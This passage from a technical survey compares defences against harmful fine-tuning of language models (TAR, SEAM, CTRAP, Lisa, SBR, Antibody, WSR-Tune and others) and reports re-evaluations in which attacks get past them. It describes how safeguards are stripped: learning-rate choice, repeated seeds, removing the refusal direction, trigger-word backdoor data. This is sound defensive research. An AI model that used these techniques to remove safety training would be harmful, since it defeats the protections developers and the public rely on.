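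1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps. This is the inner loop.
2. At regular points along that run, such as every fourth step, compute the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss L_TR on a separate batch of data.
3. Return to θ and update it with the average of those gradients and the gradient of a retain loss L_retain, each with its own weight.

The full objective is

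minimise over θ: λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The retain loss combines the usual prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations.

MLAC uses the attacker's own loss, with its sign reversed, as the tamper-resistance loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried a capped version of this, the simulated attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps, then quickly fell again. For hazardous knowledge, they therefore maximise the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, −Σ p log p, which is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is about 11.76, and the attacker's prediction loss at that maximum is the same. With this choice, the loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated run. For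 refusals, they use a preference loss, which is low if the attacked model still favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

Simulating the attacks takes a lot of compute. Running a separate attack of every length from 1 to 64 steps would take 2,080 inner steps per update, so TAR runs one 64-step attack and reuses its intermediate points. The 750 outer steps for hazardous knowledge still involve 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight A100 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

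TAR saves memory by assuming that any change in the starting weights changes the weights at the end of the simulated attack by the same amount. Differentiating through the attack exactly would account for how the attack's steps alter that change. The assumption can be far from true. If the harmful loss is ½θ² and the attacker's learning rate is 0.1, each step multiplies θ by 0.9, so after 64 steps only about 0.1% of any change in the starting point remains, but TAR's update treats all of it as remaining.

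### How well TAR resisted relearning

Tamirisa and colleagues protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct against relearning hazardous knowledge in three domains. They attacked the models in 24 to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps, varying the data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The table gives average accuracy on WMDP questions after the attacks and general accuracy on MMLU before them. Guessing gets 25% on WMDP. LLMU is an existing unlearning method.

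| Domain | WMDP: no defence | WMDP: LLMU | WMDP: adapted MLAC | WMDP: TAR | MMLU: no defence | MMLU: adapted MLAC | MMLU: TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 50.6% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 33.6% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 47.8% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 35.1% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 36.0% | 60.7% |

TAR kept WMDP accuracy after the attacks close to guessing in chemistry and cybersecurity, and fairly low in biology. This was due to the simulated attacks in training, since the initial safeguard alone left biology accuracy at 61.6%. But TAR also reduced general accuracy by 7.5 to 12.6 points before any attack. Reducing λ_TR from 4 to 1 raised MMLU accuracy in the biology test from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised WMDP accuracy after the attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

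TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. Before fine-tuning, they succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the original (14.7%). TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Generated attacks in AntiDote

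*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a second neural network, called a hypernetwork, that produces an attack in one pass. The hypernetwork takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt and outputs two small matrices, U and V, for a chosen layer. Their product is a LoRA patch, which changes the layer's weights from W to W + VU.

Training alternates between the attacker and the defender. In the attacker's turn, the model stays fixed while the hypernetwork learns to produce patches that make the model prefer harmful answers. In the defender's turn, the hypernetwork stays fixed while the model learns to prefer safe answers with the patch in place:

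L_safe = −log σ(log p(safe answer) − log p(harmful answer))

Here p is the patched model's probability and σ is the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If the patched model assigns the two answers equal probability, the loss is 0.69. If the safe answer is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other, the loss is 0.13. The defender removes the patch before computing the losses that preserve general ability, so the simulated damage does not distort them.

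Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on data that was 20% harmful, harmful scores were 5.1% to 9.8% with AntiDote, 8.1% to 13.5% with Booster, 24.1% to 33.0% with TAR and 31.5% to 44.2% with ordinary training. AntiDote had the lowest score for every model except Aya Expanse 8B, where Booster's was 0.2 points lower. Across four benchmarks, the average harmful score was 6.3% with AntiDote and 7.3% with Booster, but Booster did better on GSM8K. Task accuracy with AntiDote was about the same as with ordinary training. On a 12-billion-parameter model, AntiDote used 73.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with Booster's 82.5, and took about as long.

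Sanyal and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited control over the weights, but the mixed data in these tests is closer to what a fine-tuning service would receive. They also report low harmfulness scores across 52 attacks, many of which use prompts and leave the weights unchanged. Those results show that AntiDote has wider benefits, but they are not evidence of resistance to fine-tuning.

### Opposed gradients in SEAM

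SEAM is a self-destruction defence. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train the model so that its harmful gradient g_h and its gradient on harmless data, g_b, point in opposite directions. The penalty is the cosine of the angle between them:

L_sd = g_h·g_b / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

A small step of harmful fine-tuning moves the weights by −ηg_h and changes the harmless loss by about −ηg_h·g_b. If the cosine between the gradients g_h and g_b is negative, the harmless loss rises.

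Suppose that a model has two weights, which both start at zero, and that its harmful and harmless losses are

h(x, y) = ½(x − 3)²

b(x, y) = ½(x + 1 − y)²

At the start, g_h = (−3, 0) and g_b = (1, −1), so the cosine between them is about −0.71. One harmful step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves x to 0.3, which lowers the harmful loss from 4.5 to 3.65 and raises the harmless loss from 0.5 to 0.85. If the attacker continues until the harmful loss is zero, at x = 3, the harmless loss reaches 8. If the harmless loss were ½(1 − y)² instead, the gradients would be perpendicular and the same attack would leave the harmless loss unchanged.

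Opposed gradients can also benefit people who train on harmless data. In the example, one gradient descent step on the harmless loss moves the weights to (−0.1, 0.1) and raises the harmful loss from 4.5 to 4.8.

Minimising the cosine exactly would require the Hessians of both losses, which Wang and colleagues avoid with the same kind of finite difference as BECON. They add a term that raises the harmful loss, so that an attack needs more steps and does more damage along the way, and another that trains the model to refuse. The full objective is

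L = L_unlearn + αL_refuse + βL_sd

with α = 1 and β = 0.01.

The main test was to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score, from 0 to 100, and ability is average accuracy on four general benchmarks. Before the attack, SEAM had reduced ability only from 51.6% to 50.8%.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness: no defence | Ability: no defence | Harmfulness: SEAM | Ability: SEAM |
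|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 51.7% | 2.6 | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 50.6% | 3.1 | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 49.7% | 5.5 | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 49.8% | 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 50.2% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

SEAM protected the model in two ways, depending on the attack's learning rate. At 0.00005, sample answers were still clear refusals, so the model was safe mainly because it had kept its safeguards. At 0.0001, the answers were strings of disconnected words. This collapse requires the opposed gradients. When Wang and colleagues reduced β to 0.0001, the attack at the higher learning rate raised harmfulness to 67.5 and left ability at 47.3%.

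SEAM protected newer models less completely. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its ability is above 30%. Two models met both conditions, although they describe SEAM as robust on all the models they tried. Llama-3.2-3B reached a harmfulness of 17.5 with 40.4% ability, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6 with 35.5%. Both were still far less harmful than without SEAM. SEAM also reduced the 8B model's ability from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack.

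### Collapse after a simulated step

CTRAP specifies what the damaged model should do. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, train the model so that one harmful step would make it repeat a fixed token, such as "error", whatever the prompt. They define a collapse loss as the average of −log p(error) over all positions in ordinary dialogue. It is 4.6 if the model gives "error" a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if the probability is 90%. The objective is

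minimise over θ: L_align(θ) + λL_collapse(θ − α∇h(θ))

where h is the harmful loss. The alignment loss keeps the released model useful and safe, while the second term rewards collapse just beyond the released weights, in the harmful direction. Like Booster, CTRAP looks only one step ahead. It took 2.8 times as long as ordinary alignment.

Yi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The next table shows harmful scores for Gemma after fine-tuning on purely harmful data.

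| Harmful examples | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 7.1% | 22.6% | 43.8% | 58.2% | 65.5% |
| Booster | 4.0% | 16.4% | 47.1% | 60.8% | 66.9% |
| CTRAP | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.2% | 11.3% |

CTRAP's harmful score, averaged over the same range of attacks, was 10.4% on Llama and 1.5% on Qwen, compared with 34.2% and 22.4% for ordinary alignment. After harmless fine-tuning, its average accuracy across the three models was within one percentage point of ordinary alignment on SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K. CTRAP needs careful tuning, since in one test the harmful score rose from 2.2% at the default settings to 12.2% when λ was ten times larger or α ten times smaller.

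The evidence for collapse itself is weaker. Yi and colleagues show an answer that turns into the word "error" repeated many times, but their results tables don't include general ability after an attack. They also write that the collapse loss rises during harmful fine-tuning, although by their definition it should fall as the model collapses.

Gemma's harmful score also rises in the longest attacks, although a progressive collapse should push it towards zero. This may be because harmful answers are fluent text. A model that repeats "error" predicts them badly, so further training on them pushes it back towards writing normal sentences.

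### Fluent answers to the wrong question

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) aims for the same effect without simulating an attack or computing extra gradients. Its method, self-degraded defence (SDD), fine-tunes a model to answer harmful prompts with high-quality text on an unrelated subject. For example, the model might answer a question about killing someone with instructions for making coffee. Harmful fine-tuning then has to make the harmful answer more likely than the coffee instructions, which Chen and colleagues expect to weaken the model's general ability to write good answers.

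The SDD paper reports that harmful fine-tuning sharply reduces the protected model's general ability, while harmless fine-tuning preserves it. The paper's theory gives only limited support for its explanation of this result. It treats a language model as a simple classifier that selects features, and assumes that the fine-tuned model is a weighted average of the original and one that is nearly optimal for the new task. Under these and two further assumptions, the paper proves that general accuracy falls in some settings, but it does not prove that SDD produces those settings.

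The intuition is also incomplete, because an attacker needs to make the coffee instructions less likely after a harmful prompt, but not after a question about coffee. Whether the first change causes the second depends on how much the model uses the same weights for both prompts. Harmful answers are also fluent, so training on them need not make the model less fluent.

The goal of SDD is only to prevent harmful answers, whether or not the model refuses. A disadvantage is that, even without an attack, someone whose innocent question looks harmful may get an irrelevant answer and no explanation.

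### Attacks outside the simulation

Training against simulated attacks is useful only if real attacks resemble them. TAR trains against attacks that update all the weights at two or three learning rates. Its resistance to LoRA attacks and to some other learning rates varied. An early version also failed against attacks that trained on harmless and hazardous text in sequence, after which the model answered 58.7% of hazardous biology questions correctly. Adding a similar attack to the simulation reduced this to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues see this as evidence that developers can fix individual weaknesses, though developers of an open-weight model have to find them before release.

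Tamirisa and colleagues varied the inner loop, which simulates the attack, from 8 to 64 steps and found that longer loops kept the attacker's loss high for longer. The 64-step version gave consistent protection for about 500 attack steps. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the result depended on the order of the attacker's data. Outside researchers first noticed this dependence, and Tamirisa and colleagues traced it to a software fault that had made the test runs reuse data orders from training.

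AntiDote's hypernetwork adapts to the defender during training, which a fixed list of attacks cannot do. However, it produces a new patch for each prompt and never simulates a sequence of updates. A real attacker can measure the loss after every step and keep adjusting the weights until the model complies.

SEAM's protection depends on the attacker following a harmful gradient. Wang and colleagues also tested an attack that edits the weights directly to remove an internal direction associated with refusal. It succeeded 98% of the time on the SEAM model and 99% on the original. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%.

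### Whether later training can repair the damage

In the two-weight example, the attacker ended at (3, 0), with a harmful loss of zero and a harmless loss of 8. Training on harmless data alone would then lead to (1, 2), where the harmless loss is zero and the harmful loss is 2, still less than half its original value. At (3, 4) both losses are zero, so a model can be both harmful and capable even when the gradients are opposed at the starting point.

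Real models also have weights that make them both harmful and capable, since the unprotected Llama-2-7B became harmful and kept its general ability. SEAM trains for only 500 steps, so the protected model's weights may not be far from these. SEAM's protection depends on how hard they are to find from the released weights.

Wang and colleagues tried to repair a fully collapsed model by training it for 50 passes through 10,000 harmless, harmful or mixed examples. Its ability rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%, and its harmfulness stayed near zero. This suggests that a complete collapse is hard to reverse, but they used only one learning rate, and a partial recovery may not show up on benchmarks where the model is guessing. They also didn't test moderately damaged models, such as those with about 40% ability in the main results.

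An attacker doesn't have to repair anything, because the released weights are still available for another attempt with different settings. Wang and colleagues' tests of an attacker who tries to preserve general ability from the start are more relevant. They added the loss on harmless data to the attack with a weight of up to 0.2. As the weight increased, harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and ability rose from 42.7% to 44.6%. Every harmfulness score stayed below the threshold of 10, but the two highest were close to it, and the paper gives no results for weights above 0.2.

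### Honest users with sensitive data

Linked capability loss can also affect people with good reasons to train on sensitive material. A laboratory might adapt a model to its papers on viruses, or a charity might train one to recognise abusive messages. If the gradients from this training resemble the harmful gradient, the defence could damage their models.

TAR carries this risk although its loss is not designed to cause collapse. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when an attacked model still did badly on hazardous questions, it also did badly on general ones. They consider this acceptable in an attacker's model, but warn that honest users would have to keep hazardous material out of their data. They tested harmless fine-tuning on economics texts, which are very different from the hazardous material. Fine-tuning the biology-protected model at a learning rate ten times lower than in most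 of the attacks raised its accuracy on economics questions by about five points.

Wang and colleagues tested a closer case by fine-tuning the SEAM model on 2,000 questions that sound sensitive but are harmless, paired with suitable answers. The model's general ability rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%. It wrongly refused 8% of safe prompts afterwards, down from 16%, and still refused 98% of unsafe ones. SEAM also seems to tolerate some contamination. When 20% of an otherwise harmless dataset was harmful, ability stayed at 50.8% and harmfulness was 9.5, compared with 76.6 without the defence.

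The test on sensitive questions used LoRA, which damages a SEAM model much less than training all the weights does. Even purely harmful data lowered ability only to between 43.6% and 48.6% in the LoRA attacks. If honest users train all the weights on sensitive material, their models could therefore lose more ability than the model did in this test.

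## Penalties applied while a provider runs the fine-tuning

A provider that runs the customer's fine-tuning can add a penalty to the training run itself, instead of preparing the model for every possible attack in advance. The basic objective is

minimise over θ: L_task(θ) + λD(θ, θ_safe)

where L_task is the loss on the customer's data, which may include harmful examples. θ_safe is the aligned model that the run starts from, and D measures how far the model has moved away from it. The customer supplies only data and cannot remove the penalty, so it applies at every step.

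A lasting penalty changes where training ends as well as how long it takes. Suppose the safe model is at x = 0 and the harmful examples contribute a loss of ½(x − 1)². Without a penalty, training eventually reaches x = 1. Adding a penalty λD, with D = ½x² and λ = 4, moves the minimum of the total loss to x = 0.2, and further training brings x no closer to 1. However, the same penalty also hinders learning a harmless task that needs a large x. A good D therefore increases sharply as the model becomes harmful and only slightly as it learns the task. D can measure changes in the weights, in the internal representations, or at the final stage before the output.

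None of these methods protects published weights, because anyone with a copy can train it without the penalty. A customer who downloads a fine-tuned model can do the same.

### Penalising changes in the weights

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between two kinds of training. The provider trains on its own refusals for some steps (100 by default), then on the customer's data for more (900 by default). Alternating was not enough by itself, because the weights moved too far during each stretch. Lisa therefore adds a proximal term, which penalises the squared distance from the weights at the last switch:

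Refusal steps: minimise L_align(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_task‖²

Customer steps: minimise L_task(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_align‖²

Here w_task and w_align are the weights at the end of the previous task and alignment stretches, respectively. These reference points move, so the proximal term does not directly limit the total distance from the original safe model, and the refusal steps have to keep bringing the model back.

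Huang and colleagues prove that training converges to a point where the gradients of L_align and L_task cancel, provided that ρ exceeds the smoothness constant and some further assumptions hold. Since L_task includes the harmful examples, this stability doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on 5,000 SST2 examples.

| Method | Harmful score: 0% harmful data | 10% | 30% | Task accuracy at 10% |
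|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 51.6% | 53.6% | 95.0% |
| Alternation alone | 34.3% | 49.0% | 50.6% | 95.2% |
| Proximal term alone | 31.4% | 32.3% | 34.1% | 87.3% |
| Lisa | 34.9% | 40.2% | 43.6% | 94.8% |

The model's alignment was weak to begin with, since more than a third of its answers were harmful even after harmless fine-tuning. Lisa prevented about two-thirds of the further increase in harmful answers when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and about half when 30% was. The proximal term alone prevented nearly all of the increase but lowered accuracy by almost eight points. On GSM8K, with 10% harmful data, Lisa reduced the same model's harmful score from 52.3% to 36.8% and its accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%.

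### The redundancy argument

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Anchor* that penalising changes to a model's internals is not enough. A large model can produce the same output in many ways, so training can find weights that keep the penalty low and still fit the harmful examples. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in three ways.

In one test, the model was fine-tuned on harmful data with a penalty on its distance from the safe weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance stayed at about 0.9. Ordinary training on SST2 without a penalty moved the weights by more than 2, so a distance limit loose enough for that task would also have allowed the harmful behaviour.

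Another test penalised changes in the representations at every layer. The harmful score rose from 12% to 59% while the size of these changes stayed nearly constant, again below the level seen in harmless training.

The remaining test confined training to a randomly chosen part of the weight space. All eight trials produced harmful scores above 65%, and their weight changes were almost perpendicular to one another. Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are everywhere, so blocking a few is useless. The near-perpendicularity is not evidence for this, because random choices in such a large space would produce it anyway. Each trial also left at least a thousand trainable parameters in every weight matrix it changed. Lu and colleagues direct their argument at Booster, among other methods, but Booster reduces the length of the whole harmful gradient rather than blocking particular directions.

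### Anchoring the final hidden state

Lu and colleagues' own method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), applies the penalty where the model's internal routes meet. In the ICML 2026 lay summary of *Safety Anchor*, they describe this as locking the last step before the model outputs a word. At that point, a language model has reduced everything it has computed to one vector, the final hidden state h. It scores each possible next token t as h·w_t, where w_t is a fixed vector for that token.

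Before fine-tuning, the provider records the safe model's final hidden state, h_safe, for a few harmful requests called anchors. The training objective is then

L_task(θ) + λ · average over anchors of ‖h_θ(x) − h_safe(x)‖²

If training changes the final hidden state h by δ, the gap between the scores of a refusing token and a complying token changes by at most ‖δ‖ times the distance between their output vectors. Keeping δ small enough therefore preserves the first token of the refusal, even if the model's internal computations have changed.

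The penalty's effect depends heavily on the layer where it is applied. The harmful score was 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2 of 32, 55.9% at layer 30, and 5.8% at the last layer. The first two scores were high because later layers could rebuild the harmful answer.

The table gives results on SST2 with eight anchors and λ = 50.

| Model and share of harmful data | Harmful score: ordinary | Lisa | SBR | Task accuracy: ordinary → SBR |
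|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10% | 67.8% | 52.5% | 5.8% | 94.6% → 94.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 30% | 74.3% | 60.6% | 7.3% | 94.4% → 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 30% | 70.5% | 45.0% | 6.2% | 95.2% → 94.2% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, 30% | 70.6% | 58.7% | 10.3% | 94.5% → 93.7% |

When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on GSM8K with 10% harmful data, its harmful score was 5.6% with SBR and 71.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was similar, at 82.6% with SBR and 82.8% without it. SBR also resisted data designed to make the model comply only when a request contained a trigger word. On requests with the trigger, the harmful score was 4.7% with SBR, compared with 31.4% for Lisa.

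These results are much better than Lisa's, but the redundancy argument applies to SBR too. Eight anchors fix 32,768 numbers, while the LoRA adapters in these tests had about 42 million trainable weights. Many settings of those weights would keep the anchors in place and still let the model comply with other harmful requests. SBR works because the model's internal representations of harmful requests are so similar that a single anchor reduced the harmful score to about 6%. Lu and colleagues found that unseen harmful requests were much closer to an anchor than harmless ones (2.5 compared with 6.8). But all the harmless requests came from SST2, so some of the gap may reflect the format of that task.

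Another concern is that SBR anchors only the start of the answer. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on harmful data. Of 32 requests for which the model still gave an opening refusal a probability of at least 90%, it went on to produce harmful content for 22. They did not train this model with SBR, and SBR's low harmful scores were measured on the answers themselves, so this weakness is possible but not demonstrated. Their method, SAFEHOLD, preserves the probabilities of all possible first tokens and trains the model on complete refusals. Using both parts worked better than either alone in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

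Choosing which tokens to constrain may also help. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), a penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities reduced successful attacks more when it covered only safety-related tokens than when it covered the whole vocabulary.

### Giving suspected harmful examples less weight

Antibody's second stage does not measure distance from the safe model. Nguyen and colleagues instead use the model's own tendency to refuse as a detector. For a request x with target answer y, the score is

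r = log [p(y | x) / p(refusal | x)]

where the refusal is a generic one. A well-aligned model finds a refusal relatively likely after a harmful request, so harmful examples get low scores. Each example in a training batch then has the weight

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. If three harmless examples score 2, one harmful example scores −3 and τ = 1, the harmful example's weight is 0.2% instead of 25%.

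The provider recomputes each example's weight at every step using the current model. As the model learns the task, harmless examples score higher and become easier to distinguish from harmful ones. But if the model starts to forget its refusals, harmful examples gain weight and speed up the forgetting. Antibody's alignment stage is meant to prevent this by training the model to keep refusing after a simulated step of harmful fine-tuning.

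The weights always add up to one, so a batch of only harmful examples would train the model at full strength. Nguyen and colleagues' tests used at most 25% harmful data. The next table gives harmful scores and, in brackets, task accuracy for Llama-2-7B with 20% harmful data.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lisa | Full Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 36.3% (92.7%) | 22.9% (92.5%) | 1.5% (93.6%) |
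| AGNEWS | 34.6% (85.4%) | 20.9% (84.5%) | 1.2% (87.3%) |
| GSM8K | 23.9% (10.9%) | 5.9% (9.2%) | 1.2% (15.1%) |
| AlpacaEval | 39.5% (61.4%) | 11.4% (57.6%) | 24.2% (58.1%) |

Antibody was safer than Lisa on the three narrow tasks but less safe on AlpacaEval, possibly because general instructions look more like harmful requests than film reviews do. That would make it harder to tell harmful examples from harmless ones.

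The high accuracy on GSM8K comes from the alignment stage, since adding reweighting to the flatness term reduced both accuracy and the harmful score. Reweighting could be a bigger problem for a customer with legitimate examples that the model tends to refuse, because it would give those examples little weight.

### Freezing safety in new coordinates

A provider can also freeze the weights that matter most for safety, which amounts to an infinitely strong penalty on changing them. The difficulty is that safety depends on combinations of weights. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, proposed WSR-Tune, which rewrites each weight matrix so that the provider can freeze combinations:

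1. Run the safe model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and record the inputs to each weight matrix W.
2. Find the principal directions of those inputs, which form the columns of a matrix U, and compute W̃ = WU. Since W = W̃Uᵀ, the model's behaviour does not change.
3. Measure how strongly the loss on the refusals depends on each entry of W̃, and freeze the top 10%.
4. Train the other entries on the customer's data.

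Suppose a unit has two weights, and its input on safety data is always (1, 1), so its output on that data is w₁ + w₂. If the provider freezes only w₁, training can still change that output through w₂. In the new coordinates, the provider can freeze the sum w₁ + w₂ instead. Training can still raise w₁ by 0.1 and lower w₂ by 0.1, which leaves the output on safety data unchanged but changes the output for an input of (1, −1) by 0.2.

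In their main tests, Kim and colleagues used ordinary task data with no added harmful examples, so these tests measure protection against accidental damage. They did not report harmful scores. The next table instead gives the average share of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get past refusals) and plain harmful requests whose answers did not begin with a standard refusal.

| Model and task | Attack success: ordinary → WSR-Tune | Task accuracy: ordinary → WSR-Tune |
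|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 20.8% → 6.9% | 41.2% → 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, GSM8K | 10.0% → 1.4% | 45.9% → 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 9.3% → 5.6% | 12.1% → 13.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 3.6% → 2.7% | 67.3% → 70.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, GSM8K | 5.4% → 5.0% | 69.8% → 70.8% |

The new coordinates may matter less than it appears from these figures. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the most important weights in the original coordinates already reduced attack success to 9.2%, with 40.4% accuracy. Freezing 1% in the new coordinates worked as well as freezing 10%. The frozen part also overlaps with what the model uses for the task. On new data, it covered 53% of the activation strength for safety examples and 36% for mathematics problems.

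Freezing would probably not stop a deliberate attack. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested a simpler version, in which the provider freezes the layers most responsible for refusals. This helped against accidental contamination but not against an attacker who chooses the share of harmful data.

### What the customer loses

How much a penalty reduces accuracy depends heavily on the model and the task. In Kim and colleagues' tests, compared with ordinary LoRA training, Lisa reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy from 36.2% to 14.4% on GSM8K and from 61.1% to 31.6% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It reduced Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K by only 0.3 points.

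These methods add a modest amount of computing time, most of which recurs with every customer. Lisa took 8% longer per step than ordinary fine-tuning, and SBR with eight anchors took 7% longer. WSR-Tune's preparation took about ten minutes and the training run took 39, but a provider can reuse the result of the preparation for later customers.

### What the reference data leaves out

All these methods depend on the starting model being safe. SBR preserves the model's existing behaviour, including any harmful answers, and Antibody's detector is only as reliable as the model's refusals.

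Most of these penalties also need safety examples, and a good average on those examples can hide serious failures. If fine-tuning leaves the loss unchanged on 90 of 100 refusals and raises it by 1 on the other ten, the average rises by only 0.1. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, therefore limit the share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than a set amount. In their main tests, the loss could rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of examples. The method follows the customer's gradient unless that would break the limit, in which case it makes the smallest correction needed to stay within it. They report that it outperformed earlier defences on three tasks with 50% harmful data. In practice the limit holds only approximately, because each step estimates the share from a small batch.

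Limits of this kind do not cover requests unlike those in the reference set, and a provider cannot tell which requests to include from the subject of the customer's training data. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on 300 general harmful examples, it complied with 98.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests, a higher rate than after fine-tuning on harmful code.

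## Tests across many methods

Researchers usually choose their own data, models and attacks to test a defence, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. For example, on Llama-2-7B with SST2 data that was 10% harmful, Vaccine's harmful score was 48.2% in its developers' tests and 23.8% in tests that compared it with T-Vaccine. A few studies avoid this problem by testing several methods under the same training, and they mostly find that the methods protect less than the original papers reported.

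### Repeating the tests of RepNoise and TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested the released RepNoise and TAR models, mostly with types of attack that the original papers claimed the models could resist. Tamirisa and colleagues had described TAR as the first method to stay robust under the rigorous attacks they considered.

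The RepNoise code always used the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave an identical result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The published scores fell within the range of these runs. But at the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an attacked model without the defence.

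TAR was just as sensitive. Its developers had reported that two attacks left accuracy on WMDP-Bio near chance and that a third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the most successful run of each raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. This is consistent with the dependence on data order that TAR's developers traced to a software fault.

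Averaging attack results over seeds understates the danger for an open-weight model, because an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best result. If each run has a one in five chance of succeeding, at least one of five independent runs will succeed 67% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time.

Other ordinary changes had similar effects. Replacing the original code with a widely used training library made attacks on both models succeed more consistently, and RepNoise gave no visible protection. Some of TAR's resistance came from gradients that exploded in the first few steps and damaged the model, so a learning-rate schedule that avoided the explosion removed most of the protection. Training on text that TAR was not meant to affect also restored much of the hazardous knowledge, which suggests that TAR had suppressed this knowledge without erasing it.

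Results also depended on how the questions were asked. An early release of TAR scored no better than guessing on WMDP-Bio in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, it scored above 45%. TAR's developers later released a corrected version without this weakness, but it had serious problems with ordinary tasks, as the table shows.

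| Test, before any attack | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Corrected TAR |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 18.8% |

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured general ability with MMLU, on which the corrected model shows a moderate loss. That result does not reveal the model's near-total loss on GSM8K. The model also often answered basic biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. Although it had lost hazardous biological knowledge, it complied with other kinds of harmful requests more often.

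Qi and colleagues conclude that developers should claim protection only against the attacks they have thoroughly tested. They compare this to how safes are rated. One common rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Resistance that depends on the learning rate

Rosati and colleagues evaluated ten earlier methods with the WMDP-Bio relearning test they had used for SpecDef. For some of these methods, the table gives the number of steps the model took to pass 60% accuracy, averaged over three seeds, or the final accuracy if the runs did not reach 60% within 510 steps. NPO is negative preference optimisation, and NPO-SAM adds sharpness-aware minimisation. The last row is for a model whose developers had filtered its training data.

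| Model | Starting accuracy | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | Not reached (50.6%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | Not reached (45.6%) | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
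| Filtered training data | 40.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not reached (47.6%) | 126 |

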